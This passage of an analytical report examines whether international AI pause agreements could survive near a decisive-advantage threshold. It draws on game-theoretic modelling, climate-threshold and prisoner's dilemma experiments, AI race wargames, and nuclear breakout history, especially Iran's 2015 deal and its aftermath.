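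A pause is harder to keep between countries that are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, mostly because it doesn't depend on diffusion, which fades. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement is possible at the original cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

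If the countries are also equal in capability, whoever cheats moves ahead immediately. No inspection could prevent that, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan measures the required lead in months of full-speed progress:

| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Last month in which agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never possible |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
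| 18 months (the whole scale) | 22.8 |

The size of the lead that would be decisive is therefore one of the most important things for equal rivals to know.

Slowing the follower helps by lengthening the initial catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example by better protecting the leader's algorithms, raises it from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Both measures would mainly benefit the leader, though, and Gan doesn't model what they would cost or whether the follower would accept them.

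The countries could also agree to do more safety research. In the simulation, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it has to match the leader's rate, the chance of catastrophe with a three-year pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk, which becomes 6.8%. This raises the pause's value to each country from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring becomes more valuable, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The research requirement is worth including unless checking the safety programmes raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

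### When the race is too dangerous to restart

The game's risks are much lower than those in the simulation behind it, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating.

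Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. An agreement is then possible until month 10.4. But because this research accumulates during the pause, the pause would first have to last six months without any effective deterrent.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of disaster can stop a country from racing alone. In Gan's high-risk case, a country still gains by cheating alone, and the fear mainly stops the victim from responding.

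Gan also tries a version in which a race has a lower chance of catastrophe, 28%. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain less by avoiding a race and won't pay as much for inspections. The agreement still lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on the assumption that the danger from both programmes ends when either country reaches the top of the scale. On that assumption, a two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, the same pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

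### Comparing the inputs with data

Real computing power is growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. It also estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every 7.6 months. In the main example, the agreement fails once research capacity has roughly tripled. If computing power doubled every nine months, that would take about 28 months instead of 19.

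The follower, on the other hand, is probably too weak to represent China. Its own research is 13% as fast as the leader's, which, with Gan's diminishing returns, corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so China has about 14% as much as the United States. That share would make the follower's own research about 37% as fast as the leader's. The two nearest cases Gan calculates are 27%, where the agreement lasts until month 8.0, and 42%, where it lasts until month 2.5.

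A secret programme couldn't use all of a country's chips, so these cases may be too pessimistic. But this correction is larger than the one for slower growth, and it suggests the agreement would end much sooner.

### How much the dates depend on chosen assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control used in the payoffs, and the cost of monitoring is also hypothetical. If strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, the payoffs for cheating, mutual restraint and racing become 6.4, 4.3 and 2.2. The critical window rises to 8.9 months, and the agreement ends at about month 11. The 18.9-month date is therefore not a forecast for any real treaty. The fall in catch-up time doesn't depend on these payoffs. It happens whenever the follower's research capacity keeps growing while both countries' capabilities stay fixed.

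Gan calculates how the follower's window shrinks but assumes the leader's stays at 12 months, although a leader that cheated would benefit from extra chips too. If a leader needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, its window shrinks faster than the follower's and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If it needs to complete the whole scale, the agreement still ends at month 18.9.

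In the game, inspectors never raise false alarms, everyone believes their findings, and inspections reveal no secrets that would help a rival. The countries also know exactly how capable each side is. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make an agreement harder to keep.

At each review date, the countries in the model play a single round, comparing the pause with a race as if there were no later reviews. The model therefore leaves out renewal and renegotiation. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could help by giving both sides more future cooperation to protect. But both sides could also work out in advance that the agreement will fail at month 18.9, and knowing this may cause it to unravel earlier. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that mutual restraint is possible, because both countries still race if each expects the other to.

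The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins by passing a paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats on the first day passes the leader after 12 months but then slows down, because it has nobody left to learn from. Even if the leader waits the full three years before restarting, the leader reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Passing the leader is therefore valuable only if the follower can use its advantage before the leader recovers, for example in a cyberattack or to force concessions. If only finishing first matters, this follower has no reason to cheat, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how tempted the leader is to break it.

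## Experiments and simulation games: do people cooperate near a threshold?

The models so far assume that each side works out its best strategy and follows it. People are often more cooperative than these models assume, and sometimes more careless. The best experiments on how people behave near a threshold come from climate economics. In these experiments, a group must make a shared sacrifice to avoid a loss that would hit every member, so the experiments test a disaster threshold rather than an advantage threshold.

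### Avoiding a shared disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

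Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. If each student bought 15, each went home with €32.50. A student who bought none while the other nine bought 15 would have triggered the disaster and gone home with €22.75. As in the trust problem, a student who cheated would therefore have ended up with less money as long as the others kept their word.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and this uncertainty turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If every student bought all 20 chips, the group was sure to avoid disaster and each student went home with €30. But a student who bought only the ten cheap chips while the others bought 20 could expect €38, because the chance of disaster would rise to only 10%.

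Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges. The table shows the results for ten groups in each version.

| What the students knew about the threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
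| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

(The results for exactly 150 and for 100 to 200 are the same in both papers, which probably means that the second paper reuses those groups. They shouldn't count as a replication.)

Cooperation returned only when the students knew the threshold to within about 3%. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster, while every group in the 140 to 160 version failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not prevent cooperation. All ten groups avoided disaster when the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

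Promises also became less informative. Students who faced the widest range pledged 15.8 chips on average, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by those who knew the threshold, but their groups then bought about 77 chips, half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. In the follow-up questionnaire, students said they had used high proposals to encourage others to contribute.

### Why a few chips made such a difference

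The sharp change matches Barrett's (2013) theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When countries know where a threshold is and badly want to avoid crossing it, each can see that its own failure to do its part would bring on the disaster. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When the threshold is uncertain, one country's effort changes the odds only a little, so each country would rather leave the effort to others.

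In the poker-chip game, an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05. It also lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. The chip is worth buying only if

15/width ≥ 0.95

so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. The 145 to 155 range is narrow enough and the 140 to 160 range isn't.

This formula matters for AI because the limit depends on the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the limit would have been 100 chips, and buying 20 each would have been stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments that expected an AI disaster to kill everyone would have far more to lose, compared with what they gave up through restraint, than these students did. So the experiments don't show that uncertainty about the threshold would ruin an agreement between governments that took extinction seriously,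 though they are more worrying if governments see an AI disaster as a large but bearable loss.

The formula also assumes that some number of chips removes the danger completely. Barrett finds that if the probability of disaster declines gradually instead, coordination normally collapses, whether extreme cases are fairly likely or very unlikely.

### Repeated games and early warnings

The students in Magdeburg made a single decision, but parties to an AI agreement could watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a repeated version with 240 staff and students at the University of Western Australia, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, players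 lost 90% of their remaining money.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
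| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty cut contributions by about 15% here, compared with about half in the one-shot game in Magdeburg. Hurlstone and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with the same rules had almost the same result. Players in that experiment were certain to avoid disaster when they knew the threshold and had a 42% chance of avoiding it when they didn't.

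Part of the difference in success rates comes from the rules. In Magdeburg, a group that bought only the cheap chips reached at most 100, the bottom of the range, which gave no protection. In the repeated game, every dollar contributed reduced the risk. But players also gave much more than self-interest would predict. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that purely self-interested groups facing the full range would have contributed about $11.

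The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It probably also improved the groups' chances of avoiding disaster, although with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to luck. The wider warning had little effect. The narrower one still left a margin of 10% on either side of $120, wider than the margin at which cooperation had disappeared in Magdeburg. The precision needed therefore depends on the payoffs, and AI researchers have no general level to aim for.

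Even after the narrower warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, although $2 more from each player would have closed the gap. If governments treated the results of AI safety tests the same way, they might set a cap where a disaster threshold most likely lies and accept roughly even odds of crossing it.

Talking to each other also seems to help. In an earlier ten-round game by Milinski and colleagues, the players knew the threshold but couldn't communicate, and only half of the groups reached it. Barrett thinks the ban on communication was almost certainly the main reason the other half failed.

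### When players know the end is coming

In theory, an agreement with a known last round should unravel from the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested how far this happens in practice in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had 212 students at New York University play 20 or 30 prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew the length in advance.

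The temptation to cheat was either small or large. When it was small, a player who cheated a cooperating partner gained as much in that round as a player would gain from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. When it was large, the cheater gained three times as much, and the victim also lost more.

Embrey and colleagues measure how much trust each version of the game requires. They calculate how likely the partner must be to cooperate for a player to do as well by cooperating until the partner defects as by always defecting.

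| Version | Trust required | First-round cooperation in game 1 | First-round cooperation in game 30 | Last-round cooperation in game 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, large temptation | 100% | 48% | 15% | 0% |
| 8 rounds, large temptation | 41% | 44% | 58% | 3% |
| 4 rounds, small temptation | 42% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 8 rounds, small temptation | 19% | 57% | 88% | 9% |

One of the two middle versions is twice as long as the other, but they require nearly the same trust and produced statistically similar levels of first-round cooperation. This suggests that a long horizon helps mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable, not because players find it hard to reason backwards from a distant end. An AI agreement with many years to run could therefore still begin with little cooperation if the gain from cheating is large.

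With experience, players learned to cooperate at the start and defect near the end. In the eight-round game with the small temptation to defect, cooperation fell sharply after round six in the early games and after round four or five in the later ones. Among pairs that cooperated in the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five older experiments and found the same shift toward earlier defection once players had learned to cooperate first and defect later.

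The drift toward earlier defection may stop, however. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. Defection moved earlier for about a week and then stabilised. About 40% of the players never learned to defect first, even though they earned less than the others and knew that some partners were exploiting them. The rest mostly cooperated until some point between rounds seven and ten. Embrey and colleagues, extrapolating from shorter sessions, had expected cooperation to keep declining slowly.

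Neither experiment is a good guide to when an AI agreement would fail. Governments won't negotiate 30 AI pauses with 30 different partners, so their first agreement would resemble the first game more than the last. In first games, many players defected early and then tried to cooperate again, so breakdowns didn't follow a neat pattern. We also can't infer much about a government that could lose its independence from players who were willing to lose a few cents to an unreliable stranger.

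These games also keep the payoffs the same in every round, while the gain from breaking an AI agreement could grow. The centipede game is a closer match. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money or pass, and each pass makes the pot bigger. In theory, the first player should take the money immediately. In most experiments, players pass at first, and one of them takes the larger share before the turns run out. This is encouraging for the early years of an agreement, but in the usual version of the game both players see every move and know how many are left. A player who secretly broke an AI agreement would have a much bigger advantage.

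### Simulated AI races

Some games deal with AI directly. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to join those fields.

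Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and how to spend its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret. Research moves through four levels towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that builds it must then roll dice to find out whether its system is safe, so the prize and the danger of disaster come at the same point. The rules also let companies race ahead unless the governments act early.

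Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, which usually failed under time pressure. When teams reached a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed in the closing minutes. Teams could also cheat earlier. In one example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty against advancing AI before the necessary safety research was complete, then secretly continued the forbidden work.

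The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strong verification. But sometimes players adopted strong safety policies at the start and then turned to other goals in later turns.

The late betrayals fit the idea that temptation grows near an advantage threshold, but they could also be an ordinary last-round effect. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, after which nobody could punish a cheat. If the game had continued for several turns after the threshold, players might have behaved better, or it might have turned out that the winner could ignore everyone else.

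The evidence also comes from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, co-wrote the paper and decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The game is useful for discovering ways an agreement could fail, but not for estimating how likely each one is.

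Supporters of a negotiated slowdown have also run wargames of such an agreement. One supporter reports that the agreement often broke down, but that some measures can make it harder for a country to leave. Without details of the rules or the timing, this is weak evidence.

### The experiment that is missing

The students cooperated better when they knew where the disaster threshold was, but knowing the location of an advantage threshold could make cooperation harder, because a party would then know when cheating was likely to succeed. The climate games can't test this, since they offer no prize for crossing first. A student who contributed too little could save a few euros but couldn't take anyone else's money.

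Individual efforts also combine differently. Students could make up the shortfall if one of them bought too few chips, but if one country builds an AI that nobody can control, the other countries' restraint doesn't undo the damage. The two Magdeburg groups that failed despite knowing the threshold may be the closest parallel to AI, because one member of each bought far fewer chips than promised.

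An experiment on an uncertain advantage threshold could use the payoffs from the earlier worked example. Two players would each receive €3 if both kept an agreement to the end. In each round, permitted progress would bring them closer to the threshold, and either could secretly start to break out. The computer would reveal the violation six rounds later. A player who had crossed the threshold by then would receive a large prize, and otherwise both would receive €1. Some pairs would know the distance to the threshold to within about two rounds, and others only to within about 12.

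The worked example predicts that poorly informed players would start cheating earlier than well-informed ones if the prize were €9, but would never start if it were only €3.50. Another version could add a chance that crossing the threshold wipes out both players' earnings.

None of the experiments described here has this design, and it isn't clear whether anyone has run one that does. Such an experiment would be cheap by the standards of AI research. If poorly informed players cheated early for the large prize, negotiators would have reason to worry about agreements signed long before the threshold. If most of them waited anyway, as many players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, early agreements could be more stable than the theory suggests.

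## What nuclear programmes show about the approach to a threshold

A state's first nuclear weapon is an advantage threshold whose position everyone knows in advance. Several states have approached it under agreements meant to stop them, while their rivals watched and considered attacking. Iran is the most useful case, because its 2015 nuclear deal set limits based on how long a breakout would take.

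### Why breakout time shrinks

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the two isotopes separate slightly, and thousands of linked machines gradually raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

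Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Going from 60% to 90% therefore takes far less work than reaching 60%.

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It equals the remaining enrichment work divided by the work the centrifuges can do per month. The table applies the standard formula to 25 kg of uranium-235, which inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, and to Iran's oldest type of centrifuge.

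| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Uranium needed for one bomb | Time with 5,060 centrifuges | Time with 19,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 6,100 kg | 14 months | 4 months |
| 3.67% | 64% | 740 kg | 5 months | 41 days |
| 20% | 90% | 126 kg | 41 days | 11 days |
| 60% | 98% | 42 kg | 10 days | 3 days |

(These figures assume that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, and they ignore the time needed to rearrange the machines.)

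### How the 2015 deal set its limits

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), between Iran and six world powers, was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time to at least a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% with 5,060 old centrifuges, and keep up to 300 kg of the enriched gas, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Starting from natural uranium, those centrifuges would need 14 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Using the permitted stock would shorten that by about two and a half months, to just under a year.

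Neither limit would have been enough alone. A breakout would have taken about three months with the same small stock but all 19,000 centrifuges, and five months with 5,060 centrifuges and plenty of low-enriched uranium.

The year had to be long enough for the other parties to respond. The deal allowed inspectors to get into a suspicious site within 24 days, and a formal dispute could restore UN sanctions in a little over two months. Even if these steps happened one after the other, they would take about three months, leaving about nine months for the sanctions to work or for military action.

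This calculation covered only the sites that inspectors knew about. Inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts, so that Iran would have needed a second, hidden supply chain to build a secret plant.

The main limits in the Iran nuclear deal were due to loosen after ten years, and the cap on Iran's stock of enriched uranium to end after 15. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could then shrink almost to zero. The deal therefore had something like a known last round, and its opponents objected to this from the start.

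### From the American exit to war

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied and Iran's breakout time was about a year. The deal therefore collapsed without a party close to the threshold breaking it. But President Donald Trump objected to the deal's expiry dates, among other things, so the prospect of Iran approaching the threshold later helped to end it.

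Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them openly, in steps. It exceeded the cap on its enriched uranium stock in July 2019, then reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated its breakout time at about 12 days.

For more than two years, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 12 days, so quickly that its rivals could hardly have responded. Yet as far as anyone has verified, it didn't try to build one. One likely reason is that turning the uranium into a usable bomb would have taken months longer, during which Israel or the United States could have attacked. Anyone judging by the 12-day figure alone would therefore have greatly overestimated Iran's chance of success.

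Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. At the time of Israel's attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Stephen reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this could theoretically supply as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. But Iran's breakout time had been very short for years, so its progress doesn't fully explain the timing. Israel had also seriously weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024, which made an attack less risky.

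The bombing made Iran's distance from a bomb much harder to measure. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attack began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Without knowing Iran's stock or its number of working centrifuges, outsiders can't calculate a reliable breakout time.

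A second war began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived some sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that by November Trump was saying the United States didn't need a nuclear deal. The IAEA had by then noted regular traffic outside the tunnels where Iran probably stores its enriched uranium. In early December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

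### Do cheating, withdrawal and attack come near the threshold?

Not all other nuclear programmes follow Iran's pattern. The table draws partly on Fuhrmann's record of attacks in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

| Case | Distance from a bomb | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Not close | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet running | Israel destroyed it |
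| China, early 1960s | First test in 1964 | The United States considered an attack but held back |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Increasingly close | India considered attacks, and once called one off at the last minute |
| North Korea, 1994 | Possibly close | The United States considered an attack, then made a deal |
| North Korea, 2003 | Months from having material for several bombs | North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
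| Iran, 2025 | Days or weeks from having material for one bomb | Israel and the United States attacked |

Israel attacked the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes early because they were easier to attack then. Each depended on a single important plant, so one raid could set back the whole programme. Other governments considered attacking more advanced programmes but decided that the drawbacks were too great. As a programme approaches the threshold, a rival may therefore have more reason to attack it but less chance of doing so easily.

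Destroying a reactor doesn't make a government give up its nuclear programme. After losing its reactor, Iraq continued its work in secret and had come very close to a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, as Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The United States hadn't known how far the programme had got.

North Korea shows why cheating and withdrawal can come at different times. In 1993, after inspectors found irregularities at its plants, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. It suspended its withdrawal shortly before the three-month notice period ended. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

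But the agreement left North Korea with about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. This resembles a compute overhang, because the freeze stopped further production but preserved the means of a quick breakout. North Korea also worked secretly on uranium enrichment, a slower route to a bomb. After the United States confronted it about the enrichment in 2002, it expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It claimed it owed only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993. It then extracted the plutonium and tested a bomb in 2006.

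North Korea began cheating years before it could expect a bomb, and openly left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty once it could build one quickly. Iraq also cheated long before it was close to a bomb. Cheating this early makes sense if a hidden programme takes years and inspectors are unlikely to find it. There is much less evidence about when states withdraw, because North Korea is the only one that has left the treaty.

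Many states stop before reaching the threshold. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s, and Taiwan ended its own under American pressure in 1988. Japan has long had the plutonium and expertise to build a bomb but hasn't built one. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that a civilian programme makes secret weapons work more likely to attract attention and makes sanctions more costly. Apparently, states that can cross the threshold don't always do so when they would lose valuable trade and alliances.

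### What the statistics add

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Governments were more likely to do so when they felt highly threatened by the other state, for example after a history of violent conflict with it. An earlier version of the paper reports that fear of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attacks.

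Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but isn't an independent test. The finding about retaliation fits poorly with the individual cases, since according to Fuhrmann's own history, military costs helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. One possible explanation is that the study counts attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from carrying out an attack but not from considering it.

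*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) covers armed conflict more broadly, from 1945 to 2001. It finds that a state's risk of attack rose as it got closer to a nuclear weapon, especially in disputes over territory. Once the state had the weapon, the risk fell sharply, but not below that of states that had never sought one. This is the best statistical evidence that danger grows near the threshold. It is consistent with the raids on Iraq and Syria having come early, because the study counts attacks of any kind, not just strikes on nuclear plants.

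*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explores whether states that could build a bomb quickly can deter attacks without building one. If they can, approaching a threshold could bring some protection as well as danger.

Confidence in an agreement also seems to affect whether members comply with it. Using data from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. This fits the theory that an agreement breaks down when its members stop expecting it to last, although a more dangerous world could cause both the violations and the new programmes.

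All this evidence has a selection problem. Most states never came near a bomb, and we can't tell which of them would have cheated if they had. Some stopped early because they expected an attack or sanctions later, so the threat worked even though no attack was recorded. Rivals bombed other programmes before they could get close. The few states that did get close were unusually determined or unusually hard to stop, so an ordinary government near the threshold may be less tempted to cheat than they were.

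### Why a small violation matters more under a low limit

The importance of a violation depends on what the agreement allows. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a few hidden weapons matter little when both sides have large arsenals but could be decisive when the permitted arsenals are small.

*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the arithmetic behind this argument. Suppose a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it targets. One shot at each target halves the arsenal, two shots leave a quarter and three leave an eighth.

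| Missiles each side may have | Missiles needed to leave fewer than 100 | Hidden missiles a cheat needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | A few |
| 400 | Just over 800 | About 400 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | More than 1,600 |

To benefit from cheating, a state would have to triple its arsenal in secret under the highest limit, but would need only a few extra missiles under the lowest. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting an experienced nuclear state to 100 weapons would require less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating on a total ban would change the balance of power more.

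The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, benefited from this effect. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so inspectors didn't need to find every hidden missile. The United States considered verification "effective" if it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit. Satellites, data exchanges and short-notice inspections made this realistic, because secretly building enough missiles to matter would take a long time.

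A lower cap on AI keeps every party further from an advantage threshold, which lengthens breakout time. Unlike a limit on nuclear programmes, however, it may also give the owner of a secret advanced model a bigger advantage, because the other parties would have only weak AI. Allowing stronger defensive systems might reduce that advantage, but it would also shorten breakout time. Schelling (1960) described a similar aim for nuclear arms control, which was to make each side's forces more secure so that neither could gain much from a surprise attack.

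### When inspections are a threat

Rivals rarely accept better monitoring, even though it could deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the information that reassures one side can also help it attack the other.

In their model, one state could secretly arm while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If we ignore discounting and the cost of arming, the first state complies when

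[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

where S is the most it can lose if the deal ends and G is what it gains by arming successfully. Suppose that S is 1 and G is 3. If arming has a 5% chance of success per period, the monitor needs only an 11% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20%, the monitor needs a 50% chance. (These numbers are invented.) A state that can arm faster therefore needs much closer monitoring.

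But closer monitoring may reveal where the state's weapons are, how to sabotage its plants or how to overthrow its leaders. Above some level of monitoring, the monitor would gain more from using this information than from keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that, no deal is possible.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

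Iran now raises a similar objection. Stephen reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested inspectors might want access to the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran may also have something to hide, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

Better technology can sometimes allow inspections without exposing secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't safely accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the building was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The resulting treaty, signed in 1987, eliminated the two sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

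An AI agreement would need something similar, because the data centres that inspectors would visit also contain valuable models and research. AI's civilian and military uses look alike, and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when a technology has both of these features.

### How well the comparison fits AI

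Enriching uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment, so a state that has done half the work for a bomb needs as much time again to finish with the same centrifuges. In Gan's simulation, by contrast, the second half of the capability scale takes only a fifth as long as the first. A small error in estimating a developer's capability could therefore cause a large error in estimating its breakout time.

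A decisive advantage from AI would also be much more tempting than a first nuclear weapon. A first bomb mainly gives a state protection and doesn't let it dominate a nuclear power, which helps explain why many states that could build one haven't. Even a monopoly had limited value. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, yet the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin during that period.

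Iran's rivals could also bomb it without risking nuclear retaliation. The United States and China would not have that option against each other if inspections failed.

The JCPOA's negotiators knew how much uranium a bomb needs and how fast a centrifuge works, so they could turn a target breakout time of one year into limits on centrifuges and uranium. Supporters of an AI pause have also proposed setting its limits by breakout time, but they have no comparable figures for AI.

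## Detailed treaty scenarios and where critics expect them to break

Without a way to convert breakout time into a number of chips, anyone drafting an AI agreement has to guess how much room to leave before a threshold. Several groups have written detailed plans anyway. These plans are useful evidence of which terms an agreement needs and which terms conflict, but they can't show that governments would keep to those terms, because the writer decides what the governments in the plan do.

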